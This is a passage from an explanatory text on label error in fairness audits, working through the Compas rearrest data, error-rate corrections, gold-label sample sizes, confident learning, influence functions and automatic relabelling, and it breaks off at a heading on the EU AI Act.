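The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low rating. All the bounds hold as long as α is no larger than the smaller of a and b, which is about 0.142 for white defendants.

ProPublica published the counts for white defendants:

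| | Rated low | Rated medium or high |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 |

About 39% of the 2,454 white defendants were arrested again, compared with 51% of Black defendants. The two groups would have the same reoffence rate if another 296 white defendants (α = 0.12) had reoffended without being arrested and no Black defendants had. In that case, the police would have missed 23% of white reoffenders.

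With 296 hidden reoffenders, 1,488 − 296 = 1,192 white defendants truly did not reoffend. If Compas rated all 296 low, the 349 people it rated high without a new arrest are all real false positives, and the true rate is 349/1,192, or 29.3%. If it rated all 296 high, only 53 real false positives remain, and the rate is 4.4%. The other ranges follow in the same way:

| Measure | Black defendants, observed | White defendants, observed | White defendants, with 296 hidden reoffenders |
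|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 4.4% to 29.3% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 36.5% to 60.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 59.1% to 93.8% |

Even with equal reoffence rates, white defendants would have a false positive rate at least 15 points lower than Black defendants and a false negative rate at least 8 points higher. Under these assumptions, different rates of reoffending can't fully explain ProPublica's finding.

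The gaps could also be wider than observed. If Compas rated half of the 296 high, the white false positive rate would be 16.9% and the false negative rate 48.3%, both further than the observed rates from those for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues prove that, for any α, accounting for hidden white reoffenders can't narrow both gaps. The false positive gap narrows only if Compas rated fewer than 23% of them high, and the false negative gap only if it rated more than 52% high.

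### How many hidden cases would overturn the finding

The same counts show how much label error each conclusion can withstand. The white false positive rate would rise to 44.8% only if about 710 white defendants with low ratings had reoffended without a new arrest. That is 29% of white defendants, and it would put the white reoffence rate at 68%, far above the Black rate. No amount of undetected reoffending by white defendants can close the gap in false negative rates. Even if all 349 white defendants with a high rating and no new arrest had reoffended, the white false negative rate would still be 35%.

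These results depend heavily on the assumption that every Black reoffender was arrested. If the same share of each group reoffended without being arrested, the false positive gap could vanish when that share is 11%, and the false negative gap when it is 9%. But the false positive gap would vanish only in the extreme case where Compas rated all of these hidden white reoffenders low and all the hidden Black ones high. The false negative gap would vanish only in the reverse case, so the same hidden reoffenders can't explain both gaps.

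Allowing for false arrests would probably not help the program's defenders. If the police arrested some innocent Black defendants, and Compas had rated them high as often as it rated other Black defendants with a new arrest (72%), the true false positive rate for Black defendants would be above 45%.

Much less label error would overturn the critics' reply. High ratings had a slightly lower positive predictive value for white defendants than for Black defendants, but 33 hidden white reoffenders with high ratings, 1.3% of white defendants, would reverse that. A standard calibration test found no significant racial difference in rearrest at the same score (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden white reoffenders would make the difference significant if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could share one score, the number needed rose to 30. A cruder test, which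 looks for one shift across all scores, could find a significant difference at an α of 0.04 and would find one at 0.07 whatever the hidden reoffenders' scores.

Label error could also explain an apparent bias in the other direction. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That miscalibration would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended undetected. Those 1,001 people would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders. Lowering white offenders' scores to correct the miscalibration might therefore introduce a bias.

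The drawback of bounds is that they can be wide. Compas had an observed AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, but with α at 0.12, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Simulations by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that hidden reoffenders would usually have a mix of scores, so the extremes are unlikely, but the arrest data can't rule them out.

Bounds also don't account for other faults in the data. ProPublica checked 400 records and estimated that it had matched 3.75% of people to the wrong criminal record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects predictive values but hardly changes the observed false positive and false negative rates. The α of 0.12 comes from the inflated rearrest rates.

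### Correcting with known error rates

If the auditor knows e1 and e0, the formulas for observed rates can be solved for the true ones. If p is the share of a group with a positive label, the true share is

π = (p − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An auditor can apply it in three steps:

1. Correct the share of positives in the whole group, which gives π.
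2. Correct the share of positives among flagged people in the same way, which gives the true positive predictive value (PPV).
3. If F is the share of the group that the program flags, the true positive rate is F × PPV/π and the false positive rate is F × (1 − PPV)/(1 − π).

In the first fraud example, investigators wrongly accused 10% of honest people in group B. Of the whole group, 37% had a fraud label. The program flagged 31% of the group, or 310 people, and 247 of them had a fraud label. The correction gives π = (0.37 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.30 and a PPV of 0.774. The true positive rate is then 0.80 and the false positive rate 0.10, which match the true rates in the example.

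However, a five-point mistake in the error rate e0 changes the result by 8 to 11 points. An auditor who believed that e0 was 5% would get a true positive rate of 72%, and one who believed it was 15% would get 91%.

The division by 1 − e0 − e1 magnifies such mistakes, and the problem grows as the labels get worse. If both error rates are 30%, the divisor is 0.4, and one point of random error in the observed share becomes 2.5 points in the corrected one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows with the square of this factor. The error rates are also estimates. If e1 and e0 come from m1 truly positive and m0 truly negative gold cases, and p from n other cases, the variance of the corrected share is about

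[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² e0(1 − e0)/m0 + π² e1(1 − e1)/m1 ] / (1 − e0 − e1)².

In the fraud example, if 10,000 claimants are investigated and e0 is known to be exactly 10%, the standard error of the estimate of π is 0.5 percentage points. If the 10% is instead estimated from only 50 honest people in a gold sample, the standard error is 3.3 points, and investigating more claimants would barely reduce it.

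Researchers who use language models to judge other models' answers have run into this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three gold labels, and three of four corrected rates were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced the gap between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points. With only 48 gold cases per condition, the interval around the corrected gap included zero. Such intervals must account for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by redrawing both rates at random in each of 10,000 resamples of the data.

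### Why each group needs its own error rates

To save money, an auditor might estimate e1 and e0 once and use them for every group. In the fraud example, the investigators' e0 is zero in group A and 10% in group B, or 5% overall. If the auditor corrects both groups with 5%, the corrected true positive rate is 90% in group A and 72% in group B. The correction widens the gap from 13 points to 17, although the program treats the groups alike.

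Fiedler found the same effect in comparisons between language models. In simulations with a true gap of five points, using one set of error rates for all models could make the corrected gap less accurate than the uncorrected one. On a set of biology questions, the shared rates gave a negative gap with high confidence, although the true gap was positive. Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − e0 − e1 separately for each model before deciding whether to share error rates, but this removes much of the saving from sharing.

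Even exact error rates for each group are not enough to correct the audit if the errors depend on the program's decisions, as in the third fraud example. With the correct e0 of 10%, the correction gives a true positive rate of 101% and a false positive rate of 11%, when the real values are 80% and 20%. The 101% is clearly wrong because a rate cannot exceed 100%, but a smaller overlap between the investigators' and the program's mistakes would give a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

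### Why observed labels can't reveal their own error rates

The observed labels alone are not enough to estimate e1 and e0, because many combinations of error rates and true fraud rates fit the same data. If 37% of a group has a fraud label, perhaps 37% committed fraud and the investigators made no mistakes. Perhaps 30% did and the investigators wrongly accused 10% of the rest, or 46% did and the investigators missed a fifth of them. More data of the same kind would make the 37% figure more precise but could not distinguish between these possibilities.

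Methods meant to estimate error rates from observed labels therefore need an added assumption. One common method assumes that some cases are certain to be positive. If only 85% of the people assumed certain to reoffend are rearrested, the method attributes the other 15% to label error. Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to the Compas data with four kinds of model and estimated that 12% to 18% of white reoffenders were not rearrested, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 percentage points. A related method, which assumes that reoffending can be predicted perfectly from the features, gave an estimate of 54% or 55%. That would mean about 87% of white defendants had reoffended within two years. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the results to assumptions that don't hold and to models that predict rearrest poorly.

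Anchlia and Choi instead assume that the true label is unrelated to group, and fit a model that infers each person's true label from the features, the group and the observed label. For the classifier trained on true labels in their synthetic data, the gap in true positive rates was 0.174 when measured with the inferred labels, much closer to the real 0.197 than when measured with the observed labels. But the method can't test its assumption. On the Compas data, the inferred labels matched the observed ones 98% of the time, but that doesn't show whether the few changes were correct.

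### How many gold labels an audit needs

An auditor can avoid these assumptions about how the errors arose by having experts carefully label a random sample of cases from each group, then calculating the error rates from these gold labels alone. The sample has to be random because experts who review only flagged cases or complaints will never see the guilty people whom both the program and the investigators missed.

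For a comparison of two rates r1 and r2 that differ by d, the usual sample size per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ r1(1 − r1) + r2(1 − r2) ] / d².

The 1.96 is for a 5% significance level and the 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With false positive rates of 10% and 15%, n is 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, which rounds up to 683. But only truly negative cases count towards a false positive rate. If 70% of each group is honest, the experts have to label about 976 people per group to get 683 honest ones.

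Comparing true positive rates can require far more gold labels. Detecting a difference between 80% in one group and 75% in another takes about 1,090 truly positive cases per group. Finding that many takes about 3,600 gold labels per group if 30% of people committed fraud, and about 36,000 if 3% did.

An auditor may want to know whether a gap is large enough to matter rather than whether it is exactly zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) provides tests for whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance. These tests require more labels than a test for any gap at all. Showing that a five-point gap in false positive rates exceeds a two-point tolerance takes about 1,500 truly negative cases per group, by the same kind of calculation with a one-sided test. The tests assume the labels are correct, so they account for uncertainty from sampling but not from label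 error.

### Combining gold labels with cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of gold labels by also using the cheap ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate of an average as

estimate = (average of the cheap labels in the large dataset) − (average of cheap minus gold in the gold sample).

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates that bias. The formula does not depend on why the cheap labels are wrong.

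It therefore works in the third fraud example, where correction failed. According to the investigators' labels for 10,000 people in group B, 63% are honest and 7% are both honest and flagged. Suppose experts relabel a separate random sample of 1,000 people and find 70 honest people whom the investigators had accused, all of them flagged. Adding 7 points to both shares raises them to 70% and 14%, which gives the correct false positive rate of 14/70, or 20%. The 1,000 gold labels alone would also give 20%, but with a 95% interval of about ±3.0 points, compared with ±1.9 points for the combined estimate.

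If the cheap labels are poor, subtracting their errors can add more noise than it removes. PPI++, a version of the method, multiplies the cheap labels' contribution by a weight chosen from the data. A weight near zero leaves an estimate based almost entirely on gold labels. Chen and colleagues prove that even the basic method has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

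The older correction's one advantage is that its error rates can come from a different population, as long as errors depend only on the true class. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this with a gold sample and target data that had different shares of positives. The correction stayed nearly unbiased, while another method that learned from the gold sample was off by up to 14 points. An auditor with a random gold sample from the population being audited doesn't need this advantage.

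*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) applies a similar idea to fairness audits. The method uses the gold sample to learn, within each group, how the true label relates to the model's score and to other facts about the person, and then fills in the missing labels. Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, with gold labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Their method reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps in true and false positive rates by at least 43.5% compared with using the gold labels alone.

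The audit found no significant gap, but this is weak evidence that the model is fair. Only about 235 of the 872 patients were non-White, and the true positive rate is calculated only from those with depression, so the audit could easily have missed a five-point difference.

In one simulation by Gao and Gronsbell, an older method underestimated the gap because it wrongly assumed a particular relationship between scores and labels. With 400 gold labels, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000, that fell to less than 40%, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

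### Paired audits

A paired audit can detect discrimination without gold labels. It compares decisions about cases that are alike except for the protected attribute, as the identity-word test in *Lost in Moderation* does. For example, an auditor can find that younger applicants get more interviews than otherwise identical older ones, without knowing whether any of them deserves an interview.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés for each job showed comparable skill and experience but different ages. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the researchers made the groups equally qualified by design, the difference measures the employers' label bias.

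The team then trained classifiers to predict callbacks, first using a common fairness method that deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. Measured against the employers' decisions, the random forest had a false positive rate 3.1 points lower for younger applicants, so it seemed to favour older ones. The team then changed test labels that age had probably influenced until the groups' callback rates were equal. Against these labels, the same classifier's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, and the gap for a neural network was 9.5 points.

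The reversal is possible because each changed label moves someone into or out of the false positive calculation. In an example from the paper, the classifier selects 30 of 100 rejected younger applicants and 20 of 100 rejected older ones, so the groups' false positive rates differ by 10 points. Suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the classifier selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels makes those 15 false positives and raises the younger group's rate to 45/120. Suppose also that 20 of the rejected older applicants should have had callbacks, and the classifier selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels lowers the older group's rate to 5/80 and widens the gap to about 31 points.

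The 4.2- and 9.5-point figures are less certain than the employers' bias, because the experiment shows how many labels to change but not which ones. The team estimated how much being younger raised each résumé's chance of a callback. As published, the procedure gives callbacks to the rejected older applicants for whom age made the least estimated difference, the opposite of the stated aim. This may be a misprint, but choosing different labels could change the size of the gap.

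Paired audits can't measure how often decisions about real people are wrong. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true quality of any applicant. Equal callback rates are the right target only because the résumés are equally good by design, but real groups of applicants may differ in training or experience.

A program can also pass a paired audit but harm one group through proxy features. If a hiring program ignores age but rejects anyone whose degree is more than 20 years old, changing only the stated age will not change its decision. Changing the degree date as well would reveal the problem, but the auditor then has to decide which features are part of age and which are legitimate qualifications.

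### When the gold labels are wrong too

The experts who label a gold sample also make mistakes and may share the original annotators' bias, and the statistical guarantees don't cover this. Chen and colleagues define the truth as the human label, so their method removes the difference between cheap and gold labels but leaves any error in the gold ones. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (*A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers’ Biases*) use a small gold set to rank annotators by how unequally they treat groups, and they also define bias relative to the chosen gold standard. If the experts share a bias, the best annotator could rank last, as in the Dawid–Skene example with the misread dialect.

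The best reply to doubts about the gold labels is to calculate how many would have to be wrong to remove the gap. Suppose experts label 1,000 people in each group and find 700 honest people in both, of whom the program flagged 70 in group A and 105 in group B. To remove the five-point gap, the experts would have to have wrongly labeled 39 of the 105 flagged people in group B as honest, and none of the 70 in group A. Fourteen such mistakes in group B would be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports that changing 7 of 600 labels would remove one of its gaps and changing 50 would remove another.

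This replaces a general doubt with a specific one that others can check, though it doesn't prove that the experts are right. A second panel, ideally including people who know the group concerned, could review the 105 cases. The experts should also work without seeing the program's decision or the original label. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, by contrast, the form used to make the gold labels displayed the AI judge's verdict.

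No panel can produce gold labels for reoffending, but Fogliato and colleagues suggest that studies of wrongful convictions and surveys in which people report their own offences could help narrow the bounds.

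## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Experts can rarely relabel a whole dataset, so teams use programs to find the labels most likely to be wrong. Many of these programs compare each recorded label with a model's prediction. This works well for scattered mistakes, but a model that has learned a bias from the labels will tend to predict the biased labels, so the programs will often fail to flag them.

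### Confident learning

Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang introduced one widely used method in *Confident Learning* (2019). Northcutt later used it to count the label errors in ten popular datasets. It works in five steps:

1. Split the data into parts, often five. For each part, train a model on the other parts and use it to predict the probability of each class. The model can't have memorised these labels, because it has never seen them.
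2. For each class, take the cases labelled with it and average their predicted probabilities of belonging to it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count a case as likely to belong to a class if its probability reaches the threshold for that class. If it reaches more than one threshold, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the case out of the count.
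4. Tabulate the likely classes against the observed labels, and scale the counts up to the number of cases with each label. The result gives estimates of e0 and e1, the label error rates.
5. List the cases whose likely class differs from their label, starting with those whose label has the lowest probability, and give the list to reviewers.

Here is an example with ten invented comments:

| | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless |
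|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "toxic" | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 |
| Threshold | 0.70 for "toxic" | 0.75 for "harmless" |
| Likely toxic | 3 | 1 |
| Likely harmless | 1 | 4 |
| Not counted | 0 | 1 |

The threshold for "toxic" is the average of the four probabilities in the first column. The threshold for "harmless" is the average probability that the other six comments are harmless (0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20). The comment at 0.30 reaches neither threshold, which leaves five comments in the second column. Scaling their counts up to six gives 1.2 likely toxic and 4.8 likely harmless. An estimated 4.2 comments are truly toxic, and 1.2 of them have the wrong label, so e1 is about 29%. By the same method, e0 is 1/5.8, or about 17%. Reviewers would start with the comment labelled toxic at 0.10, then read the one labelled harmless at 0.80.

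Each class has its own threshold because models are often less sure about rare classes. If the model gives comments labelled toxic an average toxicity probability of only 0.35, a comment labelled harmless with a toxicity probability of 0.40 is worth checking, although a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would miss it.

Confident learning produces a list of suspected label errors, and people may not agree with it. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors confident learning flagged and those people recognised.

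### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much a training case harms a model's predictions on other cases. A developer could measure this by removing the case and retraining, but doing so for every case would take too long. An influence function approximates the answer from a single trained model:

influence of z on t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is a training case, t is a test case with a trusted label, and ℓ is the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the loss on a case responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would make the prediction for t worse, so the label of z is worth checking.

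Adebayo and colleagues adapted the formula to fairness audits. They replaced the loss on one test case with a measure for a whole group, GD(S), such as the model's calibration error for the members of a minority group in a labelled set S. They also considered a change in the training label y instead of a change in the case's weight:

influence of z's label on GD = −∇GD(S)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ᵧ∇ℓ(z)

The last term describes how z's effect on the parameters would change if z's label changed. Reviewers can then start with the labels that have the largest estimated effect on the group's calibration error.

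To test the ranking, the team flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels at random and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked cases had flipped labels. The method was 10–40% better than the alternatives at finding wrong labels, but this figure does not measure a reduction in disparity. Ranking cases by training loss worked badly, possibly because the models had memorised the wrong labels and so had low loss on them.

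In another experiment, the team automatically changed the labels of the top-ranked 20% of cases and trained the model a little further. Calibration improved for every group, most of all for the smallest. A theorem in the paper supports this result for models with a suitably simple loss, but it covers only calibration on the set S used to guide the relabelling. If S contains the annotators' bias, the procedure can move the model closer to that bias.

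Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested influence functions on deliberately mislabelled images. They flipped 20% of the labels in one class and found nearly 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On chest X-rays, a harder task, mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed that the results depend heavily on how developers measure harm to the trusted cases. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of them mislabelled at random, and used 5,000 other images with correct labels as the trusted set. They compared TracIn, which adds up a training case's effects over several stages of training, with LiSSA, which approximates the H⁻¹ in the formula. The table shows the share of wrong labels among the top-ranked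 10% of images:

| Method | Harm measured by loss | By the raw score of the correct class | By the correct class's lead over its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |

A random choice gave 20%. Switching from loss to the raw score greatly improved TracIn but made LiSSA worse, so a developer can't assume the usual measure, loss, is best. The best list covered only 4,500 images, so it contained about 3,700 of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels. Removing those images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for TracIn's list based on loss.

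The errors in that experiment were random, but *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looked for systematic bias in labels that record which of two chatbot answers a person prefers. Influence functions detected labels that favoured long or flattering answers, even with 50 trusted cases. But the trusted cases have to expose the bias. The study used a special set of concise answers to find the preference for length. Finding the bias in the slang example would require a trusted set with harmless comments that contain the slang word.

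### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the Shapley formula to training cases instead of features. Each case is a player, and the payout V(S) is the test performance of a model trained only on the cases in S. The value of case i is

φᵢ = C Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|),

where n is the number of training cases, C is a constant, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

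Calculating each case's value exactly would require training a model on every possible subset of the data. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the cases one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition and record the change in performance. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, they count the remaining changes as zero. They repeat this with new random orders and average the changes for each case. In three datasets, the mislabelled cases were among those with the lowest values. Reviewers who checked the lowest-valued cases first would have found the wrong labels sooner than if they had ranked cases by the effect of removing each one from the full dataset.

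Correctly labelled data can also have a low value. Ghorbani and Zou calculated how valuable the data from each of 22 British health centres was for predicting colon cancer, and one centre, in Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. Older people were more likely to develop the disease in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy people did not differ significantly. The diagnoses there may all have been right, but they didn't fit the general pattern. A developer who deleted the lowest-valued cases would remove data like this even if the labels were correct.

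### When the detector has learned the bias

A detector can fail completely, as the slang filter shows. Suppose there are 1,600 comments, 400 of each kind, and confident learning uses the filter's scores as its probabilities. The thresholds are then 0.69 for "toxic" and 0.61 for "harmless".

| Comment | Score | Labels flagged as suspicious | Labels that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | 0.80 | 80 "harmless" | 0 |
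| Neither | 0.20 | 80 "toxic" | 0 |
| Insult and slang word | 0.85 | 60 "harmless" | 20 "toxic" |
| Slang word only | 0.40 | 0 | 80 "toxic" |

The method flags 220 labels, all of them correct, and misses all 100 wrong ones. The flagged comments are real exceptions, such as toxic comments without an insult. The wrong labels look normal because the filter has learned to predict toxic labels for comments with the slang word.

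The example is borderline because a comment with only the slang word has a 0.60 probability of "harmless", just below the threshold. With a slightly lower threshold, the method would have flagged the 160 such comments labelled toxic, half of which are mislabelled. It would still have missed the 20 wrong labels on comments that also contain an insult.

Small groups have a further problem if their labels relate to the features differently from the majority's. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, created 10,000 artificial cases, 30% from a minority. They labelled 40% of the minority's positives as negative and 20% of the majority's negatives as positive, with fewer errors in the other directions. The features that indicated a positive also differed between the groups, so a single model mainly learned the majority's pattern.

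Ordinary confident learning then flagged many of the minority group's correct positive labels as errors. Deleting the flagged cases made the label bias worse, because it left a larger share of the group's remaining truly positive cases mislabeled as negative than random deletion would have.

### An audit of outlines without true labels

Parikh and colleagues, whose experiment with shrunken outlines of women's faces appeared earlier, also tested whether confident learning could reveal the bias without the original outlines. They treated every pixel as a case with two possible classes, face or background. For each image, they calculated

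estimated error rate = disputed pixels / pixels inside the recorded outline, the likely outline or both.

A disputed pixel is one where the model confidently disagrees with the label. The team averaged the rate of disputed pixels over the images in each group. To find the direction of the errors, they subtracted the number of disputed pixels outside the recorded outline from the number inside it and divided by the same total. A negative result suggests that annotators drew the outlines too small.

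The estimated error rate stayed around 3% for men, whose outlines were unaltered. For women, it rose from 3.1% with the original outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were shrunk and 15.0% when half were. With half shrunk, the direction measure was −6.1%, correctly indicating that the outlines were too small. An auditor without any correct labels could have learned which group had the worse labels and what was wrong with them.

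The method did much worse when all the women's outlines were shrunk. The direction measure weakened to −2.9%, and the estimated errors became less concentrated among women, because the model had learned to draw their faces too small. The method therefore gave a weaker warning even though the real performance gap between men and women had grown from 5.5 to 21.0 points.

Two other datasets exposed different limits. The researchers tinted some microscope images of cells and gave them coarser outlines that were about 4% larger on average. The estimated error rate for the tinted images hardly changed, from 10.1% to 9.9%. In photographs of skin lesions, the estimated rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the team added any bias. The labels for darker skin may be worse, but the lesions may also be harder to outline, or the annotators may have had different styles. Parikh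 and colleagues therefore treat the results as signs of possible label bias rather than measured error rates. A small set of verified outlines from each group could show which explanation is right.

### Automatic correction and fairness

Some methods change suspicious labels without human review. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) compared six such methods. They took standard datasets, added label errors that favoured one group, corrected the labels with each method, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the corrected data.

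The method that came closest to the original labels hardly improved fairness. It trains many models and changes the labels that conflict with the most models' predictions, so it may leave biased labels unchanged if the models have learned the bias. Measuring similarity to the original labels also favors methods that change few labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a method that changes nothing is already 90% right.

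Another method grouped similar cases and gave each one a label common in its groups. It reduced discrimination most but made the classifier less accurate. A hybrid method, which changed a doubtful label only when two different models agreed on the new one, gave the best compromise. The results may not carry over to real discrimination, because the researchers chose the protected attribute in each dataset arbitrarily.

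The team also corrected the test labels with the same methods. Three of the methods then made the classifiers look more accurate than they were on the original labels and, at high error rates, slightly fairer. Developers who use one method to correct both training and test labels can therefore mistake the method's errors for an improvement.

Li and colleagues propose decoupled confident learning, which trains a separate model and sets separate thresholds for each group. In their artificial data, it found far more of the minority's wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did. They also tested it on posts about young adults and older people, using more careful labels that rated hatefulness on eight dimensions. There it found more wrong labels than the ordinary version, with about the same precision.

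Separate thresholds also help in the slang example. Suppose 800 of the comments come from group B, where the slang word is common, and 800 from group A, where it is rare. In group B, the threshold for "harmless" falls from 0.61 to 0.55, so comments with only the slang word now reach it. The method then finds 64 of the group's 80 wrong labels. But it flags 208 labels in all, so deleting them would also remove 144 correct ones. It still finds none of the 20 wrong labels in group A.

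*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) describes a method that uses fairness to help choose which labels to correct. The method scores each label on three things: how uncertain a model's prediction is for that case, how much the label differs from those of the ten most similar cases, and whether changing it would bring the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. It then changes enough of the highest-scoring labels that each group's share should be within 5% of the overall share.

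They tested it on data about bank account fraud, with errors added only for applicants aged 50 or over. Performance, measured by AUC, was higher than with Fair-OBNC, an earlier fairness-aware method:

| Label errors in the older group | GFLC | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

GFLC also kept the groups' shares of flagged applications nearly equal at every threshold. The comparison somewhat favours GFLC, because its results come from one chosen configuration, while Fair-OBNC's are averages over 50 random ones.

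The test also suited the method's main assumption, because the researchers had shuffled the applicants' ages, making fraud equally common in both groups. Only about 1% of applications were fraudulent, so mislabelling 5% of each class in the older group raised its recorded fraud rate to about 6%. The difference between the groups was therefore a reliable sign of label error. Even so, the rule for choosing how many labels to change also adds fraud labels to the younger group, whose labels were all correct, to raise its rate towards the average.

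The rule creates errors when groups' true shares of positives differ. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have perfect labels, with 300 positives in one and 200 in the other. The overall share of positives is 25%, so the rule requires each group's share to be between 23.75% and 26.25%. It would change 38 correct labels in each group.

Parikh and colleagues left the labels unchanged and trained a network to learn how the outlines differ in style between groups, then draw everyone's outline in the style of a chosen reference group. When half the women's outlines had been shrunk, using men as the reference reduced the gap in the face data from 5.5 to 0.5 points. When all had been shrunk, it reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9. With half shrunk, none of the nine fairness and noise-reduction methods they compared brought the gap below 5.5. But someone has to know which group has the better labels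 to choose the reference. When the program chose the group with the lower training loss, the gaps fell only to 4.2 and 16.1 points. A group may also have a lower loss because its images are easier, not because its labels are better.

Automatic correction can improve fairness when developers know something about the errors, such as which group has reliable labels or that the groups have equal rates. Without such knowledge, it is safer to use detectors to choose which labels people should check.

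### Spending a limited relabelling budget

Test labels should usually be corrected first, because every later comparison of models or correction methods depends on them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), about programs that identify which meaning a word has in a sentence, argues for correcting test labels before scoring any systems. When the leading systems score within a point of one another, a few per cent of wrong labels can determine their ranking. In that project, models help to select suspicious labels, but people decide the final ones.

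Reviewers should check some randomly chosen cases from every group, including cases that no detector flagged. In the slang example, a team that reviewed only the 220 flagged labels would find no errors and might conclude that the labels were excellent. If it also reviewed a random tenth of the other 1,380 labels, it would expect to find 10 errors. Each label in that sample represents ten, so the team would correctly estimate that about 100 of the 1,380 are wrong. In general, each reviewed case should be weighted by one divided by its chance of selection.

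The remaining reviews should go to cases where errors are likely, such as those with a feature the team came to doubt after seeing an explanation. Suppose the team can review 200 of the 1,600 comments. Reviewing 200 at random would uncover about 12 wrong labels. Reviewing all 160 comments labelled toxic that contain the slang word but no insult would uncover 80, and leave 40 reviews for a random check.

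A single ranked list for the whole dataset may contain few cases from a small group, so teams should rank cases within each group and reserve some reviews for each. When teams rank labels by their effect on a disparity, they should review labels whose correction would widen it as well as those whose correction would narrow it. If reviewers check only labels whose correction would narrow the disparity, errors that hide it will stay in the data, and the model will look fairer than it is. Not telling reviewers the expected effect of a correction also reduces this risk.

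### What to record about labels

A team that corrects labels should keep enough information for others to check or undo its work:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The concept, and whose judgement defines it | Telling a wrong label from one that follows another definition |
| Every vote, with an anonymous annotator ID and the version of the instructions | Tracing errors to an annotator or a rule |
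| Whether a person, an existing record or a model supplied the label, and whether annotators saw a model's suggestion | Finding labels that may share a model's mistakes |
| The old and new labels, the reason for the change, and the case's chance of selection for review | Reversing bad corrections and estimating error rates |
| e0 and e1 for each group, with the number of cases behind each estimate | Correcting a fairness audit and stating its uncertainty |

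Ceccon and colleagues say that most frameworks for documenting datasets are descriptive, and they propose adding numerical measures of label bias, underrepresentation and proxy features. Numbers make datasets easier to compare, but estimating label bias without correct labels has the same limits as the face audit.

Each corrected dataset also needs a version number, because a model's score can change when only the labels change. The word-sense project publishes fixed versions that users can verify, and records the model version and date for every result. Keeping the old labels can also expose memorisation, because if a system had memorised the published answers, its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels changed.

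### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

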